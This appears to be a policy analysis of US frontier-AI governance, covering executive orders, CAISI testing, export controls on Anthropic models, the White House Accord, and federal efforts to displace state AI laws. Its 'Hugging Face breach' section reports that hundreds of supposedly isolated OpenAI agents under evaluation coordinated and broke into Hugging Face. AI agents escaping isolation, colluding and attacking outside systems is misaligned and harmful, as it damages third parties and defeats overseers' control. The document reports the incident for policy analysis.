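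### Why Biden's AI order did not last

Executive Order 14110 had almost none of the features that help an order survive. It mostly told agencies to write reports, guidance and rules, which Lowande and Poznansky would generally classify as easy to reverse. It led to no construction comparable to a border wall, and the government could revoke it without breaking contracts or taking back property.

The reporting duty also had too little time to gain defenders. If the rule had been in force for several years, testing companies might have earned revenue from it, and large developers might have preferred a familiar federal duty to differing state laws. Some developers objected to the reports, and few would have lost money when they ended, so in Foster's terms $\beta$ was probably close to zero.

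Partisanship then made revoking the order attractive in itself. The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal it, calling it dangerous, and Trump could keep that promise on his first day without passing a law or spending any money. Revoking a routine order rarely gives a new president such an easy victory, which is one reason so many survive.

The timing of Biden's order on AI was a greater weakness than its subject. Every change of president since 1993 has also changed the party in power, so an order signed in the third year of a term may have only 15 months before an opponent takes office. The subject does not explain why Trump revoked the order, because Biden had kept both of Trump's first-term orders on AI. Those orders promoted research and set broad principles for agencies, and neither party had campaigned against them.

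Biden's order did not fit Thrower's finding about divided government either. Republicans held the House when he signed it, which should have made it likely to last longer. One exception does not refute a finding about averages, but this one suggests that conflict with Congress protects an order only if it leads the president to compromise.

*America's AI Governance Crisis Is a Democracy Crisis* (MacCleery, 2026) describes Biden's policy as a decent start that was "written in sand." MacCleery argues that it used up time and political capital that could have gone into legislation, and gave Congress an excuse to do nothing. She is plainly right that the policy was not durable. Her argument about legislation is harder to accept, because it assumes that a bill could have passed. Biden would have needed the support of a Republican House and at least nine Republican senators, and neither party's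 leaders had a frontier AI bill close to a vote.

The order may have helped later legislation by giving lawmakers a threshold and a list of duties to copy. Its main drawback was that developers could not rely on it. A company deciding in late 2024 whether to hire staff for quarterly federal reports could see that the requirement might end in January.

### The TikTok law

In April 2024, Congress gave ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, until January 19, 2025, to sell the app's American business. If ByteDance did not sell by then, app stores and hosting companies could no longer legally support TikTok. A company that did could owe up to $5,000 per user, or about $850 billion for all of TikTok's estimated 170 million American users.

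This statute had most of the features that supporters of an AI law would want. Large majorities of both parties voted for it, and it named the company, the deadline and the penalty. On January 17, 2025, the Supreme Court unanimously upheld it against a First Amendment challenge.

Three days later, Trump ordered the attorney general not to enforce the law for 75 days. The statute allowed one extension of up to 90 days, but only if the president first certified to Congress that binding agreements for a sale were in place. Trump did not certify this. He extended the pause with four more orders, the last of which ran until January 23, 2026.

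Apple and Google removed TikTok from their app stores when the ban began, then restored it in February 2025. Attorney General Pam Bondi had told companies in writing that they were not breaking the law and that the government was giving up its claims against them. Congress had made the attorney general responsible for enforcement, so no one else had an obvious way to collect the penalties.

Defenders of the pause can point out that presidents always have some discretion over which cases to bring, and that Congress wanted a sale more than a ban. A sale eventually happened in January 2026, when a new joint venture took over TikTok's American operations. Its largest new shareholders were Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati investor MGX. ByteDance kept 19.9 percent, just below the 20 percent at which the statute treats a company as under foreign control.

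But discretion over individual cases is a weak justification for suspending an entire law for a year, particularly when Congress had set the terms for a delay. It is also doubtful that the deal meets every condition. The statute bars cooperation with ByteDance over the video recommendation algorithm, while the joint venture licenses that algorithm and retrains it on American data. Congress, however, let the president decide whether a sale qualified, and Trump approved the plan in September 2025.

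A law requiring tests of frontier models could fail in the same way. If only the attorney general could enforce it, a president could tell developers to ignore it, and they might reasonably trust him. A policy's formal status can also be a poor guide to whether it is followed in practice, since the cannabis policy survived after the Justice Department withdrew it and the TikTok law went unenforced after the Supreme Court upheld it.

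After January 2025, the TikTok statute still had more influence than Biden's AI order. ByteDance had to give up most of its American business to satisfy a law that Trump could suspend but not repeal. Companies that kept TikTok running during the pause also had to consider whether a later attorney general would honor Bondi's promise, since the government generally has five years to seek civil penalties. AI developers faced no such risk once Trump revoked Executive Order 14110.

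## What the federal government now asks of frontier AI developers

No federal law in force in late 2026 specifically requires a developer to test a frontier model before releasing it, or to report dangerous results to the government. The Trump administration asks developers to cooperate through agreements with CAISI, an executive order from June 2026 and an accord that six companies signed in September. A developer can legally turn down any of these requests. But in June the Commerce Department used export controls to take two Anthropic models off the market for almost three weeks, so refusing a voluntary request may still be risky.

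### What CAISI can ask for

As of June 2026, Congress had mentioned CAISI in spending instructions but had not passed a statute authorizing it. The commerce secretary could therefore change its mission without a new law, as Howard Lutnick did in 2025. He could also close the office, subject to the annual spending law's limits on reorganization.

Anthropic and OpenAI signed the office's first testing agreements in August 2024. They agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release, and to work with it on measuring and reducing risks.

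CAISI's parent agency, NIST, writes technical standards and has no general power to regulate companies. CAISI cannot fine a developer, make it hand over a model or block a release. A developer can refuse to sign an agreement, or leave one under its terms. It can also negotiate over whether testers get a version of the model without safeguards, which matters because safeguards can hide what a model can do. If CAISI finds a serious problem, it can warn the developer and other agencies, but the developer decides whether to fix it.

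Developers still have reasons to cooperate. Government experts may know things about weapons or foreign hackers that a company's own testers do not. A good relationship with the Commerce Department also helps a company that needs export licenses.

### The June 2026 order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. Most of its text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), deals with the government's own cybersecurity and with finding and repairing flaws in widely used software. Section 3 covers frontier developers. It gave agencies 60 days, until August 1, to set up the following process:

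1. Agencies develop a classified way to measure how capable AI models are at advanced cyber tasks, and set a threshold.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic spying and protects military networks, decides which models are "covered frontier models". The director first consults other officials, including the president's science adviser and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).
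3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building meets the threshold.
4. If the model does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defenses.

The 30 days run until the trusted partners get the model, so the public may wait considerably longer.

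The Treasury, the Pentagon (through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (through CISA) lead this work. They must consult the commerce secretary through NIST's director. The order does not mention CAISI, the office that already had testing agreements with developers.

The threshold concerns only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify. President Biden's order covered models based on how much computation was used to train them, which a developer can calculate for itself. A capability threshold can cover a small model that is unusually good at hacking, but a developer cannot be sure where a classified threshold lies until the government tells it.

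Section 3 also states that it does not authorize a mandatory license or preclearance for new models. This limit applies only to section 3, and another clause preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, including export controls.

### The 90-day draft

The White House withdrew an earlier draft of the order on May 21, and Politico published a leaked draft the next day. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, found the signed text nearly identical to the leaked draft. The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) identified two notable changes. The first was to the period of government access, which the draft had set at up to 90 days and some industry officials had wanted to limit to 14. The second added the commerce secretary to the officials whom the lead agencies must consult.

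Few words changed, but cutting the access period by two-thirds matters a great deal to companies that release new models every few months. An agency making this change through notice and comment would have had to explain it publicly. The White House made it within 12 days, and the public could read the draft only because someone leaked it. Officials may have had their own doubts about 90 days, so companies did not necessarily cause the change. Either way, the episode shows that only a few people need to agree when a president makes policy by order.

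### The export controls on Claude

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the government directed Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, to a more limited group.

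Anthropic received a federal export-control directive at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, according to Mint's *Anthropic ‘abruptly’ disables Fable 5, Mythos 5*. It was the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. Anthropic called the directive a misunderstanding but shut off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for every customer to make sure it complied. The government was worried that users could get around the safeguards on Fable 5's cyber abilities, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Anthropic described the problem as narrow and said it had not received detailed written support for the government's position.

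Under export law, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export. A developer whose model runs inside thousands of other companies' products cannot easily check every user's nationality, so a ban on access by foreign nationals can shut down the whole service. The Commerce Department probably has no power to license purely domestic releases, but for almost three weeks it used export law to much the same effect.

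A court might not have upheld the directive. Anthropic could have argued that chatbot users never receive the model itself, just as companies that rent chips in foreign data centers never receive the chips. But a lawsuit would have taken time, and cooperation brought the models back fairly quickly. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reports that the department lifted the controls and that access began returning on July 1 (Stanciuc, 2026). Lutnick announced that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (quoted in Republic World, *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*).

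### Is this a licensing system?

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 openly on June 26. At the government's request, it instead gave the model to a small group of partners and shared their names with officials. Chief executive Sam Altman called this "bad news." On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a think tank that opposes much of Trump's agenda, uses these events to argue that the process is "voluntary" in name only. The center thinks the treatment of Anthropic threatened every other developer. It accepts that restricting Mythos may have been legitimate, but objects that the president can act in secret. For example, an administration could give its political allies early access, or delay a competitor of a company the president's family had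 invested in. The center offers no evidence that either has happened.

The center's argument is persuasive about those two releases. The government decided when the public could use both models, and Lutnick used the word "approve". It is less clear that future releases will work the same way. A licensing law would normally set the standard a company must meet, a deadline for the decision and a way to appeal. Without those rules, a developer has less protection from an arbitrary decision, but officials may also let a dangerous model through without testing it. A better test of the argument would be a case in which a developer refused a request and released its model anyway, but no such case is publicly known.

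The order's framework should have answered some of these questions. In late July, the review process and the definition of a frontier model were still unclear (Hess, 2026, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*). An official then said the framework was final (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). But the White House had not published it by September 10 (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*) or October 13 (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

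Adam Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, points out that the public does not know which models the framework covers or whether developers may share models with foreign governments. Some secrecy is reasonable, because publishing the cyber tests could help developers train models to pass them. But that reason does not justify keeping the deadlines, the agencies' duties or a developer's right to refuse secret.

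### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now develops the Grok models, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes its four commitments:

- Monitor models during training and use for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and stop them from hacking or gaining unintended access to computer systems.
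- Set up an internal team to check that these controls work and fix any problems.
- Have an independent external auditor assess the controls.
- Have an independent committee of the board of directors oversee this work and receive reports from the team and the auditor.

The one-page Accord has no penalties and suggests only that turning the steps into law may make sense "over time". Trump called the approach "self-policing".

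The companies met with administration officials on December 3 and set deadlines, according to a White House statement cited in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By December 31, they are to form the internal teams, hire the auditors and announce how they will implement the controls. By January 31, 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards, and they "will aim" to have held a board committee meeting.

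These commitments go further than the June order in one respect, because they cover models during training as well as before release. But each company hires its own auditor, and until the companies agree on common standards, an auditor can do little more than check whether a company followed its own rules. The signatories plan to meet regularly to write these standards, though Crowell & Moring warns that this could raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating to slow development.

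The Accord also leaves out some developers. Its six signatories do not include Microsoft, which the Center for American Progress lists among the companies building frontier models, or Chinese developers such as DeepSeek.

A company that broke its public promises could face some legal risk. The FTC can sue companies for deceiving consumers, and has often done so over broken privacy promises. The FTC might argue that a developer misled customers by advertising an audit that never took place. That case would be difficult if customers had not relied on the promise. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can also fire commissioners who pursue it against his wishes.

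### Order 14434 and the Super Intelligence Force

Trump signed Executive Order 14434 on the same day as the Accord. The order directs agencies to use "super intelligence" and "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" and "AI" in official communications and documents other than statutes. It does not require them to alter earlier regulations or contracts.

In computer science, "superintelligence" usually means a system far more capable than any human, but the order applies the term to ordinary AI as well. It also gave officials 60 days to draft a statutory definition for Congress to consider. The order by itself gives developers no new duties unless Congress changes the existing definition of AI.

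Agencies have begun renaming their offices. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* reports that the Pentagon's AI office changed its name in November, while its programs continued as before. Under Marine Corps guidance, existing rules on security, privacy and purchasing still apply. CAISI is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

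The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on October 4, could affect developers more. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the task force, and its vice chairs are FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon technology official Emil Michael and federal personnel director Scott Kupor.

The Force has 120 days to report to Trump on AI's risks and opportunities and on what role the federal government should play. Counting from the announcement, the deadline is February 1, 2027. The White House has released few details, but Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* describes a charter covering cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the costs of excessive regulation. The Force will also examine whether the law should require AI developers to tell the government about security breaches, hacking and attempts to bypass safeguards.

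At its first meeting in mid-October, the Force adopted its charter and asked the president's science advisers to study cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models, according to RedState's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). The Justice Department has since set up its own task force to coordinate AI investigations and work with Clayton's group. In *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), the law firm Bracewell says the task force's practical effect is not yet clear.

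The Force can recommend a reporting duty but has no power of its own to impose one on companies.

### The case for speed and cooperation

The administration argues that the United States must stay ahead of China and that heavy regulation would slow it down. *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026) presents the June order as part of a wider effort that began with removing Biden's AI policies. Clayton told The Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high" (quoted in STL.News, *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy*, 2026). At the signing of the Accord, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026).

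Cooperation has advantages when a technology changes every few months. In April, Anthropic revealed the hacking abilities of an early Mythos model, and by early June the president had ordered agencies to design a process for testing such models. Congress could hardly have passed a law in that time. Agencies can also revise a voluntary process once they learn which tests are useful, and engineers may speak more openly with officials who are not looking for violations to punish.

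Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objects that the Super Intelligence Force lacks a lasting strategy backed by Congress. Her colleague Josh Gottheimer questions whether it will produce real protections or just publicity.

Clayton's own examples give the critics some support. He expects AI oversight to develop through dialogue and points to risk management under the Securities and Exchange Commission, which he once chaired, and the Federal Reserve. Both work closely with the companies they supervise, but Congress also gave them power to demand records and penalize violations, and a bank cannot simply withdraw from supervision.

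Speed was a good reason to start with an order in June 2026, but that reason weakens over time and does not justify the government still relying on voluntary promises several years later.

### Who can require what

The table below covers federal authority only. State laws add duties of their own.

| Function | Federal basis | Who could end it |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-release testing | Voluntary: CAISI's agreements and the framework under Order 14409 | Either side of an agreement; a president, by revoking the order |
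| Incident reporting | No general duty for AI incidents; voluntary guidance from NIST, the NSA and CISA | The agencies, by withdrawing the guidance |
| Security standards | Voluntary: the Accord and NIST guidance; contract terms for federal suppliers | Each company for its own promises; agencies for guidance and future contracts |
| Outside audits | Voluntary: the Accord | Each signatory |
| Whistleblower protection | Statute: general laws, with no federal protection specific to AI safety | Congress |
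| Power to halt a release | Statute: export controls, which reach foreign users and can disrupt a domestic service; no general power over domestic releases | Commerce, by lifting a control; a court; Congress, by changing the law |

Federal statutes protect some whistleblowers but leave gaps. A 2016 law lets an employee confidentially give trade secrets to the government to report a suspected violation of law. But if a company ignores an alarming test result that no law required it to act on, the employee may have no violation to report. A separate law protects employees of federal contractors who disclose a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. It could help some workers at AI companies, but courts have little experience applying it to AI.

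The government's strongest power is to stop access to a model, and its weakest is to find out what has gone wrong inside a company. This is awkward because officials need information to decide whether a model is dangerous enough to stop.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attack lasted from July 11 to 13, and Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI concluded on July 20 that its agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

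The June order's framework did not address this danger. It provides for government access before a developer gives a model to outside partners, but these agents caused harm during the developer's own testing.

Several federal laws deal with cyber incidents, but none clearly required OpenAI to tell the government that its agents were responsible:

- Securities rules require public companies to disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. OpenAI was still a private company.
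- A 2022 law on critical infrastructure provides for reports to CISA within 72 hours, once a rule puts the duty into effect. It applies to organizations that suffer an attack, not to the company whose software caused it.
- Defense contractors must report incidents that affect systems holding certain military information. An attack on Hugging Face would not count unless it also affected such a system.
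- The main federal hacking law makes breaking into computers a crime, but it does not require anyone to report one. Prosecutors would also have to prove that a person intended the break-in, which is difficult if the agents acted without instructions.

California requires developers to report some critical safety incidents to a state office. The state's definition of such incidents focuses on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risk, so it is unclear whether this breach qualified. Hugging Face may have had separate duties as the victim if the agents took personal data.

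Much of what OpenAI disclosed therefore seems to have been voluntary. It published its technical report on August 26, the same day METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, released theirs. METR described the agents' reasoning and collaboration, which suggests OpenAI shared internal records with it, more than any federal rule required. But OpenAI decided which outsiders could study the incident, and a developer more worried about lawsuits might have revealed much less.

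Federal investigators can demand records once they know about an incident. Learning about it is harder, especially if the victim does not notice the attack or cannot tell whose agents were involved.

NIST, the NSA and CISA have since issued ten voluntary practices for when AI agents act without instruction and get around their operators' controls. The agencies advise developers to shut down the unwanted behavior, confirm they have contained it before the agents resume work, and notify the government, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. Following this advice would give officials much earlier warning, but federal law does not require it.

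Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research group, argues that voluntary reports have proved insufficient and calls for mandatory incident reporting, power to investigate serious cases, and more visibility into how developers use models internally. The president could do part of this without Congress by reviving the reporting duty that Biden based on the Defense Production Act, but the revived duty would be as easy to revoke as Biden's was.

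## State AI laws and the executive effort to displace them

A president can revoke an earlier president's order on AI, but not a state law. California has required frontier developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents since January 2026, and a similar New York law takes effect on January 1, 2027. In December 2025, Trump told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws in court, withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" laws, and look for federal rules that could override them. By late November 2026, this effort had produced no court ruling against a state AI law, though legislators in several states had dropped or delayed bills.

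### What it takes to override a state law

Under preemption, valid federal law displaces state law. The doctrine comes from the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which makes the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties "the supreme Law of the Land." The clause does not mention presidential orders.

In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court rejected a president's attempt to override state law. An international court had ruled that American courts must reconsider the convictions of 51 Mexican citizens because officials had not told them they could contact their consulate. President George W. Bush issued a memorandum telling state courts to comply, and Texas refused. The Supreme Court held that no treaty or statute gave the president power to make the ruling binding on state courts. It has let some presidential agreements with foreign governments override state law, but Trump's order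 on state AI laws does not rest on such an agreement.

Congress can preempt state law in three ways:

- A statute can say that it overrides state law.
- Federal regulation of a subject can be so thorough that it leaves no room for the states.
- A state law can conflict with a federal one, because a company cannot obey both or because the state law obstructs what Congress wanted to achieve.

An agency's rule can also preempt state law, but only if Congress gave the agency power over the subject. The federal law must regulate private parties, because the Supreme Court held in 2018 that Congress cannot order state legislatures not to pass laws. A statute giving developers the right to follow only federal testing standards would probably meet this requirement.

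No federal statute sets testing standards for frontier models, so a state testing law has little federal law to conflict with. A week after Trump's order, the law firm ZwillGen wrote that state AI laws remain enforceable unless a court or Congress acts (*Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws*, 2025).

### What the states require

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, covers developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. New York's RAISE Act closely follows SB 53 after Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes to the version the legislature passed.

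| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
| What they publish | A safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | A safety framework and information about their models |
| When they report incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 72 hours of determining that an incident occurred |
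| Who receives the reports | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |

SB 53 requires a developer to explain in its framework how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a danger such as a model helping with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

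SB 53 does not require an outside audit, but large developers must disclose the extent to which they used outside evaluators. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that California enacted another AI law, SB 813, in 2026. The version introduced in 2025 proposed that private organizations approved by the state attorney general certify developers' safety practices. Illinois also has a frontier AI law, SB 315.

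These laws fill several of the gaps in federal law. California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. The Hugging Face breach began with this kind of internal use. The law also protects employees who work on catastrophic risks if they report a specific and substantial danger to the public, even when the company has broken no other law.

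Each developer writes its own framework. California can fine a developer for ignoring its framework, but SB 53 does not set the result a model must get on a biological weapons test before release. Neither SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act allows the state to stop a release. The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature first passed would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version dropped that ban.

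States also cannot replace the federal government on national security. The cyber threshold under Trump's June 2026 order is classified, so a state office can't use it to check a developer's results. A state could not decide which countries may receive a model, either. In 2000 the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law that penalized companies for doing business in Burma, because it interfered with sanctions that Congress had left to the president.

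### Executive Order 14365

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025, five months after the Senate voted to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from the reconciliation bill. The order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), acknowledges that the administration "must act with the Congress" to create a national standard. Until that standard exists, the order directs agencies to act against the states in five ways.

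| Who must act | Task | Deadline | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department | Set up a task force to challenge state AI laws | January 10, 2026 | Created on January 9; the department later supported xAI in two cases |
| Commerce Department | List "onerous" state AI laws | March 11, 2026 | Missed the deadline |
| Commerce's broadband agency | Make states with listed laws ineligible for some broadband money | March 11, 2026 | Still had not issued the guidance on September 30 |
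| Federal Trade Commission | Explain when federal law on deception preempts state AI laws | March 11, 2026 | Proposed a statement on July 1 |
| Federal Communications Commission | Consider a national reporting standard for AI models | 90 days after Commerce's list | No deadline until the list appears |

Commerce's list matters most because two of the other parts depend on it. It must include laws that require models to "alter their truthful outputs" and laws that unconstitutionally force developers to disclose information. The second category could include SB 53, which relies mainly on disclosure. Commerce had still not published the list when Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026) appeared in the spring.

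The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) would have a difficult legal case even with the list. Congress gave it power over communication by wire and radio, which does not obviously include safety tests on AI models. In 1986, the Supreme Court told the FCC that an agency "literally has no power to act, let alone pre-empt" state law unless Congress confers that power.

The FTC went further on July 1, 2026, two days after *Trump v. Slaughter* confirmed the president's power to fire its members, when it voted 2–0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes the proposal as treating a law like Colorado's as "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme." The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC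 has no authority to preempt state law.

The FTC's theory is that a state may force a developer to deceive its customers by requiring it to make a model's answers less accurate. Some laws might do this, but a developer that adjusts a hiring tool to avoid discrimination is not deceiving anyone if it discloses the adjustment. A policy statement also would not bind a court, and after *Loper Bright* judges would decide for themselves what the FTC Act means.

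The order's exemptions for state laws on child safety, data center infrastructure and states' own use of AI apply only to the bill that White House advisers were to draft for Congress, so the Justice Department can still challenge a child safety law. ZwillGen describes the child safety exemption more broadly, as covering the federal preemption effort generally.

Congress could also block funding for the order. Six days after Trump signed it, Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced a bill that would bar agencies from spending money to carry it out, and he also filed the same text as an amendment to a spending package, according to Broadband Breakfast's *DOJ Launches Task Force to Challenge State AI Regulations* (2026).

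### The broadband money

Congress created the $42.45 billion Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment program in 2021 to extend high-speed internet service. After the administration cut construction costs, about $21 billion remained. Trump wants to deny states with onerous AI laws the money for purposes other than building networks, such as training workers or connecting patients to doctors online.

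The BEAD amounts are large enough to worry state officials. New Hampshire received $18.6 million for construction and has nearly $200 million left, according to *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (Keith, 2026).

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce agency that runs the program, has repeatedly postponed its rules for spending this money. Commerce Secretary Lutnick told senators in April that he expected a plan within two months. In June NTIA's head promised guidance over the summer. Broadband Breakfast's *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round* (2026) reports that the agency's September 3 notice covered only a new round of construction and left other uses for later. At the end of the month, six senators (three Democrats, two Republicans and an independent) were still asking for the remaining rules.

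NTIA's chief of staff said in March that the restriction would affect only "a handful of states" (Broadband Breakfast, *Roth*, 2026), but legislators could not tell which laws she meant. In April, Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, asked Lutnick whether the standard was not to legislate on AI at all. Lutnick answered that the states and the administration should develop best practices together (Broadband Breakfast, *Lutnick Aiming for Non-Deployment Guidance ‘Over the Next Two Months’*, 2026).

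The condition is legally doubtful. Congress can attach conditions to grants, but it must state them clearly enough for states to know what they are accepting. The 2021 law was about broadband and predates most state AI laws. The order limits the condition to what federal law allows. House Democrats go further and call the condition an impoundment. That claim would be stronger if NTIA kept the money unspent than if it moved the money elsewhere within the program.

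A state would probably struggle to challenge the condition before NTIA applies it. Until then, every state with a large balance has a reason to be careful and courts can't easily review the rule, so delay helps the administration in one respect.

The administration has already used the same program to seek concessions on state laws about internet service rather than AI. California had until November 1, 2026, to accept a $1.42 billion construction grant on terms that would stop it from enforcing its internet regulations for 14 years, according to *Trump Administration Could Nullify California Internet Protections* (Dayen, 2026).

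### xAI's cases against Colorado and Minnesota

The Justice Department's first intervention against a state AI law came in Colorado, as Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reports. The state's 2024 law, SB 24-205, required developers and users of "high-risk" AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in decisions on matters such as jobs, education and health care. It also required risk assessments and disclosures, but did not address catastrophic risks from frontier models.

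Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued over the law on April 9, 2026, before it took effect. National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026) describes two of its main arguments. The company argued that Colorado was violating the First Amendment by making xAI change the output of its Grok model. It also argued that the state was regulating business far outside its borders, since the law could apply to a system that affected a single Colorado resident.

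On April 24 the Justice Department moved to join the case. It argued that the law violated the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection by making companies prevent unintentional differences between groups while exempting some efforts to increase diversity. Because this argument rested on the Constitution, the department did not need to argue that Trump's order overrode the law.

Three days later, a magistrate judge approved an agreement between xAI and Colorado. The state would not enforce the law until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction, and xAI would wait to make that request until Colorado had finished its rules or replaced the law. The agreement paused enforcement, which Mondaq's *Colorado AI Law In Flux* (2026) describes as a court blocking enforcement, but the judge did not decide whether the law was constitutional.

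Colorado replaced the law on May 14 with SB 26-189, which relies mostly on notices to consumers and takes effect on January 1, 2027. EPIC said the new version removes many important safety and testing requirements. The lawsuit may have strengthened the case for a rewrite, but it was not the only cause. Colorado had already delayed the original law once after complaints from businesses and some consumer advocates, and the governor's working group on revising it dates from the fall of 2025. According to Mills, the state attorney general scheduled an October 26 hearing on rules for the new law, with enforcement still suspended.

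The Justice Department also supported xAI's challenge to Minnesota's ban on "nudification" tools, which produce realistic nude images of people (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). The law allows penalties of $500,000 per violation. On September 4, a federal judge refused to block the law, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months after the governor signed it to sue. The judge also found that the public interest favored the state. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* notes that the judge did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win its First Amendment claim. The company has appealed.

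We can infer fairly little from the two cases about SB 53, California's frontier AI law. It does not regulate discrimination or images, so the equal protection argument would not apply. The claim about business outside the state also looks weak, because in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law on pork even though most of the affected farms were in other states.

A First Amendment challenge to compulsory disclosure is more plausible. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they moderated several kinds of controversial speech. A developer could object on similar grounds to publishing its views on catastrophic risk. The state would reply that SB 53 mostly requires companies to disclose facts about their own safety practices.

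### Does the order deter states without preempting their laws?

*How the Executive Branch Is Reshaping AI Federalism* (Ko and Stroud, 2026) argues that the order can work even if the administration never wins in court. States keep their legal power to regulate AI, but threats of lawsuits and lost funding make legislators less willing to use it. Ko and Stroud call this "managed federalism" and say courts are badly placed to correct it, because judges review conflicting laws rather than bills that never pass.

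Their first example is a Utah bill by Republican Representative Doug Fiefia, which would have required AI developers to publish safety protocols, report incidents and protect employees who disclose problems. A committee approved it unanimously, but it failed after federal officials and companies opposed it. Federal pressure is a plausible cause, though industry lobbying alone can defeat a bill. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Fiefia withdrew the bill and plans to reintroduce it in the next session, so it may only be delayed.

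The second example, from Arizona, is weaker. Legislators had shown interest in a proposal to require labels on misleading AI-generated media, but they lost interest after Trump signed the order. Ko and Stroud took part in those early discussions, and their account rests on their own impression of why the legislators lost interest. Many proposals fail at that stage for reasons unrelated to federal action.

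Evidence from two other states is better because legislators there cited federal pressure themselves. Missouri legislators said a bill on liability for harm caused by AI could cost the state $900 million in broadband money. In Louisiana, representatives said they had pulled or stopped work on four bills after the governor's office told them the White House opposed them. Both accounts appear in Broadband Breakfast's *Missouri Lawmakers Fear AI BIll Could Jeopardize Non-Deployment Funds* (2026), which relies on local reporting.

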